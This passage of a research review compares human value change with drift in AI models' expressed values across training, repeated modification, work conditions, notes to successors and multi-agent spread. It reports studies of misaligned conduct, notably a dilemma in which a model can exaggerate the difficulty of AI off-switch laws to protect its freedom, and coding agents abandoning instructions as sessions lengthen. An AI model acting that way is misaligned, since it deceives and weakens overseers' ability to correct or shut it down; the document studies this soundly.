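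Dividing a score by the years between waves does not give a yearly rate, because the formula squares the shift, so a steady trend that lasts twice as long scores about four times as high. The researchers therefore adjust for the time between waves when they compare countries. The index also doesn't measure direction, so a country that moved one way and then back would score high twice despite ending where it began. Scores were generally higher between the second and third waves, in the 1990s, than later. Latvia has a score only for that period, so it may look more changeable than it usually is.

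Some of the swings are suspicious. India scored 0.015 between the fourth and fifth waves and 0.100 between the fifth and sixth. Poor fieldwork could produce such a jump, so the researchers counted respondents who gave the same answer to a whole list of questions. Countries with more such respondents did not have higher scores. Restricting the index to 45 questions asked consistently from the second wave onwards gave similar results. These checks would not catch a change in the kinds of people interviewers reached.

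*Cultural Churn* finds more change in countries undergoing faster economic and social development and in "tight" cultures, which have strict norms and tolerate little deviation. Kay (2024) reported the same link with tightness in an earlier analysis of 75 countries. The link fits Inglehart's account of conformity, in which people resist a new norm together and later adopt it together, although strict norms might be expected to slow change. The associations in *Cultural Churn* are tentative because there were 31 possible explanations to test and only 71 countries.

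### Whether countries are becoming more alike

Countries have tended to move apart on most of the values that Jackson and Medvedev studied, which complicates any human standard for the direction of value change. They used 40 questions that appeared in every wave of the World Values Survey. The standard deviation between countries' average answers, which grows if countries move apart, tended to increase for 27 of the questions. It increased most for questions on tolerance and obedience, such as whether homosexuality, divorce and euthanasia are justifiable.

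Between the first and latest surveys of each country, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan. Average acceptance of divorce, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in both countries but at different speeds, from 0.45 to 0.74 in Australia and from 0.10 to 0.15 in Pakistan. Jackson and Medvedev describe the two countries' early answers as not so different, which is true for obedience, but Australians were already much more accepting of divorce.

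Countries have diverged, but it is less certain by how much. The spread between countries in attitudes toward homosexuality rose by 141% from the first wave to the last, but the first wave covered few countries, so part of that increase may come from countries added later. A fairer test used the same 33 countries throughout. They were further apart in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but grew no further apart in the 2010s. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that divergence has gradually slowed.

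Neighbouring countries have become more alike in their values. The standardized association between geographic closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the first survey wave to 0.35 in the seventh. Similar wealth predicted similar values more strongly throughout.

Countries can also move in a common direction while growing further apart. *Cultures and Persons* describes an analysis in which support for freedom of choice and equality rose in almost every nation, but fastest in knowledge economies. *Are the World's National Cultures Becoming More Similar?* compared 18 countries in the late 1990s and early 2010s and found a general shift towards traits typical of rich Western countries. The countries became more similar in the qualities parents want in children, but moved further apart on moral issues. The distances between countries stayed about the same on personal values, which are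 closer to Schwartz's values than the other two measures are. Jackson and Medvedev's finding on tolerance may therefore not extend to values in general.

The common direction also has exceptions within countries. Eriksson's *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports on a survey of 90 societies. Norms for everyday behaviour had mostly loosened over twenty years but had become stricter for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour.

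### The dispute over modernization

Traditional modernization theorists predicted that industry, trade and modern technology would lead all countries towards the values of Western democracies. In Inglehart's version, the change depends on whether people feel secure, so it can reverse. In *Cultural Evolution*, Inglehart argues that growing insecurity triggers an "authoritarian reflex", in which people rally behind strong leaders, demand conformity and reject outsiders. He attributes the recent rise of authoritarian movements in rich countries to inequality, since these countries have no shortage of resources. Other theorists expect wealth to have different effects in different places. Shmuel Eisenstadt proposed that each society modernizes along its own path, and Samuel Huntington expected conflict and renewed division along old religious and cultural lines.

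Jackson and Medvedev compare Canada and Hong Kong. Income per person rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both places between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened by half. They take this as a sign that the effect of wealth depends on the region, but add that Hong Kong's transfer from British to Chinese rule in 1997 may also have mattered.

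A defender of Inglehart's theory could reply that values depend on how secure people felt when they were young, and that societies take forty to fifty years to show the result, so a place that became rich recently should lag behind one that has been rich for generations. The delay makes the theory hard to refute with surveys that go back only to 1981. A better test would compare people in Canada and Hong Kong who grew up at similar levels of wealth. If large differences remained, the delay could not be the whole explanation.

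Studies also disagree about whether values or development change first. *Measuring the dynamics of cultural values* finds that generational changes in values come before changes in human development, which makes it unlikely that development causes them. The analysis described in *Cultures and Persons* finds influence in both directions across 49 nations, with wealth predicting later support for freedom and that support predicting later wealth. But it estimates some of the earlier values by extending later trends backwards, which makes it weaker evidence about timing, despite the number of nations it covers.

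None of these theories gives a single direction in which human values change. Growing support for obedience in children would match the trend in Pakistan but oppose the trend in Australia, so a standard for the direction of change has to specify its society and period.

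## Experiments on AI models whose expressed values change

Researchers can study value change in AI models without the years of waiting that studies of people require. They can save a copy of a model every few hundred steps of training and ask each copy the same questions, or start thousands of identical agents and give half of them a worse job. These experiments are therefore better than panel studies at showing what causes a change, but worse at showing how long it lasts, because most follow a model for only a short time. Only a few of them measure Schwartz's values.

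### How training changes a model's stances

A developer first trains a language model to predict a vast amount of text, then trains it to behave as an assistant. The assistant training usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, and in preference optimization, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) compared how much each training stage changes a model's answers to questions that involve values. The study used 550 questions on eleven topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. At regular points in training, the model answered each question five times. Another model, GPT-4o, then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic. Averaging these estimates gives three probabilities for each topic, which add up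 to 1.

Drift magnitude is the change in one of these numbers from the start to the end of a training stage. If the average probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.40 to 0.78, the magnitude is +0.38. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's training steps it takes for the number to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.09 means the number reached that range in the first 9% of the stage's steps.

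Those results are for the neutral stance on immigration in a small version of Llama 3, trained with supervised fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. Training took about 6,000 steps and the researchers saved a copy every 500, so the model had nearly finished changing by around the first copy. It may have changed even faster than the drift time suggests.

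The direction of change depended on the data. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the neutral stance by only 0.01 and support for immigration by 0.15. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72% of those in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both collections to teach models to follow instructions, so nobody chose these changes.

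Part of the change may be in how often the model declines to answer. WildChat's answers came from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that often declined to take sides, and 62% of a sample of the neutral examples were refusals. A model that learns to decline questions about immigration counts as more neutral, whatever position it would take if it answered.

Preference optimization mostly changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues suggest this is because the better and worse answers in ordinary preference data differ more in style than in stance. To test this, they had a model write two answers with opposite stances to each of 9,453 prompts. They marked the supportive answer as better in one version of the data and the opposing answer in the other. The table shows how far three common methods, PPO, DPO and SimPO, then moved the fine-tuned Llama model's stance on immigration.

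| Preference data | Method | Support | Neutral | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Ordinary | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
| Ordinary | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 |
| Favouring immigration | PPO | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Favouring immigration | DPO | +0.53 | −0.51 | −0.02 |
| Favouring immigration | SimPO | +0.15 | −0.12 | −0.03 |
| Opposing immigration | PPO | −0.02 | −0.06 | +0.08 |
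| Opposing immigration | DPO | −0.06 | −0.40 | +0.46 |
| Opposing immigration | SimPO | −0.06 | +0.05 | +0.02 |

The explanation fits DPO well, since DPO hardly changed support with ordinary data and changed it a lot with slanted data. It fits PPO badly, because on immigration, abortion and climate change, PPO raised support less with data slanted towards support than with ordinary data. Bhatia and colleagues point out that PPO penalizes a model for moving away from its fine-tuned version. This penalty explains why slanted data had so little effect, but not why ordinary data had more.

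The differences between the methods may also come partly from the settings. The learning rate, which determines how much each step changes the weights, was twenty times higher for DPO than for the other two. The settings follow common practice for each method, so the comparison is a fair guide to what developers would see, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

Bhatia and colleagues describe the changes from ordinary preference data as minimal, which slightly understates them. SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, about 70% of the largest fine-tuning change reported above. Their main finding still holds for most of the combinations they tried and across two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 3.

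Both measures have weaknesses when used for monitoring. Drift magnitude compares only the start and the end, so a stance that moves away and comes back scores zero. Drift time means little when a stance barely moves, because the stance is then close to its extreme throughout. A low drift time can therefore indicate either a fast change or almost no change.

Experiments on newer and much larger models give some support to the finding about fine-tuning. In 2026 Google DeepMind's interpretability team applied supervised fine-tuning, but none of the later training stages, to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models behaved much like the released versions on tests of refusals, unsafe answers, cheating on a coding task and choices in ethical dilemmas. This surprised the team, which cautions that the result may not apply to other model families or to future versions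 of Gemini. The tests also measured safety more than values in general.

### Whether repeated modification erodes alignment

Bhatia and colleagues followed models through one round of training, but developers may modify a system many times. In November 2025, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal proposed the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. They hypothesize that an aligned system, meaning one that behaves as its developers intend, will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if the developers select for alignment using fixed and unreliable measures.

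The argument comes from an analogy with heat. A warm pot in a cold room is in an unusual state, with the fast molecules in one place, and random motion gradually spreads them out. An aligned system is also in an unusual state, because only a few of the possible settings of its weights and memory would produce the intended behaviour. If later changes are more or less random, they are more likely to move the system out of that state than to keep it there.

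Clymer and colleagues themselves find this argument "suspiciously general". Any particular kind of misalignment is also an unusual state, so random changes should disturb it too. Drift would favour misalignment only if there were many more ways to be misaligned than aligned. They think this is possible but know of no test of it.

Even if the hypothesis is right, drift might be slow. In the paper's simulation of 10,000 agents with different tendencies to drift, alignment declined roughly with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. At that pace, alignment falls about as much between rounds 100 and 1,000 as between rounds 10 and 100. When the simulation started with fewer slow-drifting agents, alignment declined much faster, and nobody knows which starting point is more realistic.

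Clymer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on whether models drift when nobody selects for alignment. They fine-tuned two models and tested them on dilemmas where acting properly conflicted with protecting themselves. In one dilemma, officials are considering a law that would require off switches for advanced AI, and the model can give an honest technical assessment or exaggerate the difficulties to protect its freedom to operate. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model showed little drift. GPT-4o mini chose the misaligned option more often at first and then less often, which the hypothesis does not predict. The researchers call the results inconclusive and do not know why the two models differed.

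They also doubt the hypothesis because the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero appeared mostly benign, even though the model learned to solve problems without any training to be harmless or honest. Most of the misalignment they had seen in other models resembled characters from the training text or behaviour that training had rewarded. They guess that the hypothesis is either wrong or not a practical problem, though they consider it a real possibility for more powerful systems.

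A reader of their post added that when further training damages a model's fine-tuning, the model will most likely fall back towards its pretrained behaviour rather than acquire new goals. The reader also objected to using "drift" for a system that becomes misaligned because its training rewards something other than alignment. The results of Bhatia and colleagues fit this objection, because their models moved quickly towards the stances in the training data rather than at random, as molecules do. For a developer who updates a model every few hours, the content of the new data may therefore matter more than the number of updates.

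### Repetitive work and stated attitudes

An agent's expressed values can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas describes a 2026 experiment on whether working conditions affect the political attitudes agents express. The experiment included 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

In each session, the experimenters told the model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and gave it a technical document to summarize. For half the agents, a manager accepted the work quickly and gave specific feedback. The other half had to revise adequate work five or six times, and each time the manager replied only that it still did not fully meet the requirements. The experimenters also varied whether the manager was respectful or curt, how the team divided its pay, and whether poor performers risked being shut down and replaced.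 Afterwards, each agent rated its agreement with political statements from 1 to 7.

Agents that had done the repetitive work expressed less faith in the legitimacy of the system. The shift was 2% to 5% of the scale, or roughly 0.1 to 0.3 points, and was largest for the statement that society needs radical restructuring. Of the three models, only Sonnet 4.5 became more favourable to redistribution and trade unions. Neither pay nor the manager's manners made a big difference.

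The standardized shift reached 0.6 SD, for Sonnet 4.5. This SD is the spread across repeated runs of one model, so it cannot be compared with the between-person SDs of the Dutch panel without conversion. Copies of one model given nearly the same instructions may answer very similarly, which would make the SD small and a small shift look large.

It is less clear why the work had this effect. The unexplained rejections may have caused it, but an agent that revises its summary six times also has a longer session, and agents with a specified character tend to lose it as a session grows. The experimenters could have separated these explanations by giving a third group equally long work with helpful feedback. If that group's attitudes had not shifted, the rejections would be the likely cause.

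The experimenters ran a smaller follow-up to test whether the shift could outlast a session. Agents each left a note for a future copy of themselves, and new agents read these notes before doing only the easy version of the work. New agents whose predecessors had done the repetitive work still expressed more radical attitudes than the others.

The notes rarely mentioned politics, but they almost always described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its successor to "remember the feeling of having no voice". The instructions may have encouraged this by asking agents for the most important things they had noticed, learned or realized, for use in a different setting. Agents in ordinary use mostly write notes on how to do a task, which might carry less of the shift. The follow-up was also too short to show whether a shift grows, fades or stays the same as successive agents rewrite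 the notes.

Kiley and Vaisey distinguished between settled dispositions and active updating in survey answers. An agent without notes fits the settled disposition pattern perfectly, and giving it notes makes it fit active updating instead. The same model's expressed values can therefore stay completely stable or change steadily, depending on whether its operator lets it keep notes.

### The role-playing objection

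Many people would deny that these agents underwent anything like a change in values. Language models are trained on many stories about workers under bad managers, so a model placed in a similar situation may simply continue the story with a plausible character, the resentful worker. A reader of Imas's post argued that human class consciousness depends on material interests and economic dependence, which the agents lack, and that the models in the experiment were adopting a character to fit the context.

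Imas accepts much of this and says the agents are, in a sense, role-playing. The problem is worse because the models sometimes wrote that they seemed to be in a study. A tedious task followed by a political questionnaire looks like an experiment, and a model may give the answers the experiment seems to call for. The students who spent half an hour praising kindness and then rated its importance may have done something similar.

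Other studies show how easily context changes a model's stated politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that their stances shifted with the choice of terms, the political assumptions in the question, and what users revealed about their own ideology. These shifts can grow within one conversation. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) had Llama and Qwen models debate simulated users for five turns. The models adopted the positions of left-wing users 48% of the time in the first turn and 82% in the fifth. For radical right-wing users, the figures were 9% and 19%.

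If five turns can do this, a single measurement of a model's stance partly reflects the conversation in which it was taken. An evaluator who wants to know whether the model itself has changed has to hold the context fixed, for example by asking the old and new versions the same questions in fresh sessions.

The objection is strong against the claim that the agents came to believe something, but weaker against a claim about expressed values, which covers answers and actions whatever produces them. Imas gives the example of an agent that decides insurance claims. If a tedious week makes it play a character who distrusts the company, its decisions may change, which would affect claimants whether or not the character is "real". However, the experiment measured only what agents wrote in questionnaires, short posts and opinion pieces, not whether their decisions changed.

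Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on actions in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*. They gave agents stored memories that revealed a preference, such as impatience or a tolerance for risk, then set tasks where that preference did not apply. For example, an agent that has noted a user's impatience over restaurant bookings might allow too little time for a medical database search. Across the eight models tested, agents with such memories chose worse settings for their software tools at rates of 38% to 83%, compared with 5% to 12% for agents with neutral memories.

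These rates overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use, because Dabas and colleagues repeatedly refined the 105 scenarios to make the test demanding. The memories were also about preferences, not political attitudes. Still, the study shows that a stored description can change what an agent does in unrelated work, which the experiment on working conditions did not show. The reader who made the role-playing objection also thought the finding about notes was important, however one interprets the attitudes in them.

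### Simulated people who kept the wrong values

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* tested whether AI agents can play people with stated values and keep to those values. It used 1,238 simulated people based on respondents to the World Values Survey. Each had a biography, a way of talking and an assigned position on two dimensions, from traditional to secular values and from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Each took part in about six conversations on topics such as water limits for farmers and the retirement age. After every conversation, the agent stored a summary, including any change in its stance.

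Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the values each simulated person expressed. On the strict measure, a simulated person with an assigned leaning had to show it clearly, and a balanced position did not count. The table gives the results for the three models that played the simulated people.

| Model | Showed the assigned values in the first two conversations | Drifted later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 1.9% |
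| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 6.4% |

Few of the simulated people drifted, but more than half never showed their assigned values. The biographies seem to have been part of the reason. In a smaller test with 82 simulated people and no biographical details, GPT-4o showed the assigned values 71% of the time. Simulated people told to be persuasive were especially likely to depart from their assigned values, perhaps because the models argued for whatever position they could defend best.

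Given this initial failure, the low drift rates may mean that the models consistently expressed tendencies of their own rather than the values they were assigned. Six conversations would hardly alter such tendencies. The overall distribution supports this reading. In the profiles assigned at the start, 10% of the simulated people combined traditional values with a strong concern for survival. By the end, the judge put 18% of those played by GPT-4o in that group, and 37% to 39% of those played by the other two models. Moderate profiles became rarer with all three models. A population's expressed values can therefore end up far from the intended ones even though hardly anyone drifts after the first two conversations.

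The paper states that its low drift rates align with the stability of human values in long-running studies, citing Bardi and colleagues and the 2026 study of adolescents by Vecchione and colleagues. These are odd choices because both include many teenagers, whose values are less stable than adults'.

By a rough calculation, the simulated people's values were much more stable than those of the real school students studied by Bardi and colleagues. If the students were split into a higher and a lower half on one value, and their scores followed a bell curve, the students' correlations of .58 to .68 would imply that 26% to 30% of them were in the other half nine months later. Much of that movement would be fluctuation in their answers, but it is far more than the simulation's 2% to 6%. The comparison is unreliable, because the simulation's measure counts only people who cross a boundary in a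 judge's estimate of their whole conversation history.

The paper cautions that its conversations do not correspond to the way human values develop over time. Six conversations might be equivalent to an afternoon, or to six important arguments spread over a decade. Without a known relationship between conversations and time, the percentage that drifts cannot be converted into a yearly rate, and agreement with a human study of nine months or three years would be a coincidence.

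The percentages are also small enough for errors by the judge to matter. Two people rated 40 of the conversations, and their agreement with the judge was moderate. If the judge's verdict changes a few times in a hundred when the person has not changed, that alone could produce drift rates like these. The researchers could check this by having the judge rate the same conversations twice and counting how often its verdict changes, much as survey researchers estimate fluctuation before looking for lasting change.

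### Coding agents that follow some values more than others

*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents were more likely to abandon an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than one that protected them. Violations tended to increase as an agent completed more tasks, especially when code comments contained arguments against the instruction. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 followed this pattern, while Grok Code Fast 1 moved away from privacy instead.

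An operator who looks only at the agent's actions would see its priorities shift towards security over a working session. But the agent may be returning to priorities it learned in training after briefly following an instruction that went against them. Adults in the Dutch panel also came to value security more, so a coding agent could change in the same direction as people for reasons unrelated to growing older.

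### How a shift spreads between agents

Agents increasingly work in groups and read one another's answers, so a change in one agent's expressed values may spread to others. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured this spread in *ValueFlow*, using 56 values from a questionnaire by Schwartz. For each value, agents answered ten yes-or-no questions about behaviour, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 to 10. They then made some agents express extreme support for or rejection of a value, and let another agent read those answers before it gave its own.

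They summarize the effect as a slope, β. If the average score of the answers an agent reads rises by one point, its own score rises by β points. An agent with a β of 0 ignores the others, and one with a β of 1 moves as far as they do. Averaged over the 56 values, β was as follows:

| Model | Average β |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.56 |
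| Gemma 3 27B | 0.61 |

Small differences in β have large effects when answers pass through several rounds. Liu and colleagues tracked three values, with β of 0.98, 0.59 and 0.28, through successive layers of agents, where each layer read the previous layer's answers. If every layer passed on a fraction β of the shift it received, 90% of the original shift would remain after five layers for the first value, 7% for the second and almost nothing for the third. The experiment showed the same pattern, with the first shift persisting and the last fading within the early rounds.

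Values concerned with the welfare of others were the most resistant, with an average β of 0.45 in Qwen 3 8B. The values that spread most easily, such as preserving one's public image, depended more on social circumstances. A shift in a central agent affected the final answers more than a shift in an agent at the edge, and an agent that read many unaffected answers passed on less of the shift.

Liu and colleagues deliberately used prompts that produce extreme answers, so the slopes show how far the effects of a strong push spread, not how often such pushes occur. They also limit their conclusions to expressed values. The closest human parallel may be the conformity that Inglehart and colleagues proposed as a cause of fast change in societies. A group of agents with slopes near 1 could shift together within minutes, even though each would give stable answers if tested alone.

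### Agents that edit their own values

Most of these experiments change an agent's expressed values from outside. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) let agents rewrite their own values. They gave Claude Opus 5 short statements based on Schwartz's four broad categories and had it improve a program over fifteen sessions of up to thirty minutes each. The openness statement, for example, told the agent to prefer bold changes over safe adjustments. In the main experiments, though, the framework restored the original statement before every session.

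On one programming task, they also ran a version in which the agent could edit its statement and keep the edits. With fixed values, the openness group did best, averaging about 572,000 points, and the conservation group did worst, averaging about 512,000. With editable values, the same groups came first and last, but they averaged 557,000 and 537,000, a gap one third as large.

The scores measure how well the programs worked, and different values can produce equally good programs, so the scores don't establish that the agents' values converged. A preliminary reading of the edited statements suggests another explanation. The statements grew to several times their original length, and most became highly specific to the task. An instruction to favour bold changes might gradually turn into a list of techniques for one kind of problem. Psychologists define values as guiding choices across many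 situations, so such a list would no longer be a value.

A person's values can also narrow to fit a job, but a run in this experiment lasted at most seven and a half hours. The study did not test how the edited statements would affect an agent on a different task. If an agent kept its new list for unrelated work, its original values might have little influence, even though nobody had replaced them with opposite ones. An evaluator who compared only the agent's scores on openness and conservation could miss this change.

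### Older and newer models

Newer models have replaced nearly all the models tested in these experiments. By December 2026, the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Opus 5.5 had already succeeded Claude Opus 5, one of the most recent models tested. The results for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and GPT-4o are older, and the finding about repetitive work comes from three models that their developers have since replaced.

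Newer models are not always more stable. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was slightly less susceptible than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, but Gemma 3, newer than both, was the most susceptible of the five models. Differences between developers may matter more than age. The three models in the experiment on repetitive work came from the same period, but only Sonnet 4.5 changed its stated views on unions and redistribution.

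More capable models may also respond more to written values. Liang and colleagues also gave the openness and conservation statements to two cheaper Claude models. The openness group still did better with Sonnet, but with Haiku the two groups scored about the same and hardly improved from one session to the next. If this pattern is general, notes and self-descriptions could influence the behaviour of stronger agents more, and the small shifts that older models passed on through their notes would be a poor guide to how much newer models might change.

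## Putting human and AI change on one scale

The Dutch panel measures human change in between-person standard deviations per year. An AI experiment may measure change in a different kind of standard deviation, after one short task or one round of training, in a model that runs as thousands of copies. To compare the two, an evaluator has to convert the units, choose how to measure time for the model, check that the questions measure the same thing in people and models, and decide whether the copies correspond to one person or to a population.

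### Two meanings of a standard deviation

Studies of people usually divide a shift by the spread between people, while studies of AI models usually divide it by the spread between repeated runs of one model. In the experiment on repetitive work, for example, Imas reports shifts of up to 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7, and of up to 0.6 standard deviations (SD). If both figures describe the same result, the SD between runs was 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 points. People differ more than that, and if their answers had an SD of 1.5 points, the same shift would be 0.2 of the SD between people.

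Real surveys can replace the assumed 1.5. The closest human measure is probably the General System Justification Scale, eight statements about whether society is fair and works as it should. One of them, that society needs to be radically restructured, is nearly the same as the statement on which the agents moved most. *Is use of the general system justification scale across countries justified?* (Vesper, König and colleagues, 2022) reports answers to the scale from 1,361 working people in Great Britain, Germany and France. *Assessing System Justification in Czech Population Using the System Justification Scale* (Remr, 2023) reports answers from a representative survey of 1,419 Czechs. *From the perspective of the Construal Level Theory* reports answers from a psychology experiment. For attitudes to redistribution, VoxDash's *Faith Matters Survey, 2011* shows how Americans answered a single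 question on whether the government should reduce income differences.

These surveys used different answer scales, so the table converts each SD to a scale from 1 to 7. For example, the British SD of 1.43 is on a scale from 1 to 9, which has a range of 8. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so the converted SD is 1.43 × 6/8 = 1.07.

| Respondents | Between-person SD on a 1–7 scale | A 0.3-point shift in human SDs |
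|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1.07 | 0.28 |
| Germany | 1.21 | 0.25 |
| France | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| Czech Republic | 1.20 | 0.25 |
| Participants in the experiment | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Americans, single question on income differences | 2.21 | 0.14 |

The four national samples all give about 0.25 SD, less than half of the 0.6 SD between runs. The other two rows show how much the choice of human sample and question can matter. The participants in the experiment leaned left on average and may have been more alike than the people of a whole country. Their answers to the eight statements were also less consistent with one another, so high and low answers offset each other in the average. The American figure comes from a single question, with no averaging, which helps explain the wide spread.

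In the Dutch panel, a typical adult's lasting position on a value moved by about 0.6 SD in twelve years and 0.26 SD in two. Someone who confused the two kinds of SD would therefore mistake a shift equal to about two years of human change for one equal to twelve. Faith in the system is not a Schwartz value, so even the two-year figure is only an illustration.

The spread between runs also depends on test settings such as temperature, which controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. When the temperature is near zero, repeated runs barely differ, so a trivial shift can equal several standard deviations.

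Some studies use the spread between test scenarios instead. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored eight models' political leanings from −100 to +100 during role-play in twenty scenarios. Grok's score fell by 8.44 points from the first stage to the last. Its scores had an SD of 30.83 across scenarios, so the fall was 0.27 SD. Claude's SD was 12.98, so the same fall in Claude's score would have been 0.65 SD.

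The spread between runs is still the right unit for deciding whether a shift is real. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026), a fairness audit of language models, made enough calls to GPT-4.1 to detect changes of 0.10 to 0.17 SD between two rounds of testing. But an easily detected shift can still be small compared with the differences between people, so a study should also report the shift in points so that readers can divide it by a human SD.

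### What counts as a year

Suppose a coding assistant's answers give security 0.3 human SD more weight in July than in January. In those six months, its developer made 26 weekly updates and one major release. The change can be expressed as 0.3 SD in half a year, an average of 0.012 SD per update, or 0.3 SD in one model generation. The half-year figure looks fast beside a human rate of 0.18 SD a year, and the per-update figure looks slow.

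Calendar time works as a scale for human change because a year brings people a fairly regular amount of experience. A released model with fixed weights and no stored notes does not change over time. If the answers given under one model name change from one month to the next, the provider may have changed the model behind it. Of the four models in *Auditing a Moving Target*, three could not be tested again under the same name or through the same access path. Google had replaced the model behind the name "gemini-3.7-flash", and documented the change. Only GPT-4.1 remained available as the same dated version.

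Measuring time in conversations makes sense only for an agent that keeps notes. Conversations also differ greatly in how strongly they push a model to change. In *PoliticsBench*, the average model moved by 0.61 points on the 200-point scale over the whole role-play, with no consistent direction, but debates with partisan users have produced much larger shifts.

Training updates are closer to the cause of most lasting change, but they vary in size. A complete retraining counts as one update, and so does a checkpoint made after five hours of user feedback. Model generations also vary in size, because companies decide what to call a new generation.

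Calendar time is the best unit for comparing AI change with human change, despite its faults. Users and regulators need time to notice a change and respond, and more frequent updates don't give them more of it. Counting updates is more useful for finding out what caused a change.

### How small updates add up

A developer might let each weekly update move a value by up to 0.18 SD, as much as a typical Dutch adult's value moves in a year. Over a year, 52 updates of that size can add up to a large change. If their directions are unrelated, they partly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of the number of updates, reaching 0.18 × √52 = 1.3 SD. If they all go the same way, the total is 0.18 × 52 = 9.4 SD.

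Most cases probably lie between these extremes. If the correlation between any two updates' shifts is r, the typical total after n updates is

0.18 × √(n × [1 + (n − 1) × r])

The table uses this formula for one year of updates, with 0.18 SD allowed each time.

| Updates | Unrelated directions (r = 0) | Slight agreement (r = 0.1) | Same direction (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
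| Monthly | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Weekly | 1.3 | 3.2 | 9.4 |
| Daily | 3.4 | 21 | 66 |

The largest totals are impossible on a real questionnaire. If people's answers have an SD of 1.2 points, weekly shifts of 0.18 SD in one direction would move a model's answers from one end of a 1–7 scale to the other in about 28 weeks. Its answers would be more extreme than almost anyone's long before that.

To keep the yearly total at 0.18 SD, each weekly update could move the value by 0.025 SD if the updates move it in unrelated directions, but by only 0.0035 SD if they all move it in the same direction. That is about 0.004 points on a seven-point scale, so comparing each new version with the previous one would almost certainly miss it.

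The total change therefore depends heavily on whether successive updates move values in the same direction. Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, compared older and newer models from four companies on faults such as flattery and false balance. After a major version change, the newer model scored lower in 26 of 30 comparisons. After smaller releases within a generation, scores fell about as often as they rose, as one would expect by chance.

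This is weaker evidence of steady movement than it looks. The study includes only one major change per company, so it shows that different companies moved in the same direction but not whether one company's successive updates did. Some agreement is also to be expected, because developers try to reduce flattery and several of the faults are forms of it. Values that nobody is trying to change might move less consistently.

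Studies of more releases give mixed results. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) tested four years of models by adding "right?" to the end of a statement. This made older generations more likely to agree but newer ones less likely to. The reversal suggests that a push in one direction can overshoot.

Political even-handedness, by contrast, rose and then fell across OpenAI's models. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) scored how consistently models treat opposing political sides. The scores were 47.2% for GPT-4.1, 61.0% for o3, 64.7% for GPT-5, 52.1% for GPT-5.1 and 43.0% for GPT-5.2. The changes between successive models add up to 39 points, but GPT-5.2 scored only 4 points below GPT-4.1. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found a weak trend across six companies towards answers that other models also give. The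 trend mostly disappeared when the researchers compared models of similar size, and the newest Claude generation moved the other way.

An evaluator can't assume that shifts will cancel out or that they will continue in the same direction. Even a correlation of 0.1 between shifts, which would be hard to detect in a short series of releases, more than doubles the yearly total for weekly updates.

### Whether the questions measure the same thing

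A questionnaire has measurement equivalence across two groups if people with the same underlying attitude give the same answers in both. This can fail even between neighbouring countries. Vesper and colleagues found that average scores on the system justification scale were not comparable across Britain, Germany and France. Differences in how people responded to the statements hid about half of the gap between the British and the French. They also had to drop two statements that fit poorly with the rest, including the one about radical restructuring, on which the agents shifted most. That statement therefore measures the attitude badly in at least three countries, although Remr kept it in the Czech version.

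Researchers can check a questionnaire on AI models by testing whether other ways of asking give the same result. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) used 5,144 situations to compare models' Schwartz values in three formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses, and wrote their own answers. For the 17 model set-ups with complete data, the median correlation between the value rankings was .73 for ratings and choices, .50 for choices and written answers, and .43 for ratings and written answers.

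In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, consistently chose a different response in the paired comparisons, and discussed legal options and safety in its written answer. An average of the three would describe none of them well. The low correlations may exaggerate the inconsistency, because scoring programs had to identify the values in the written answers and often gave different results. Still, a model's values could appear to change between two tests only because the tests used different formats.

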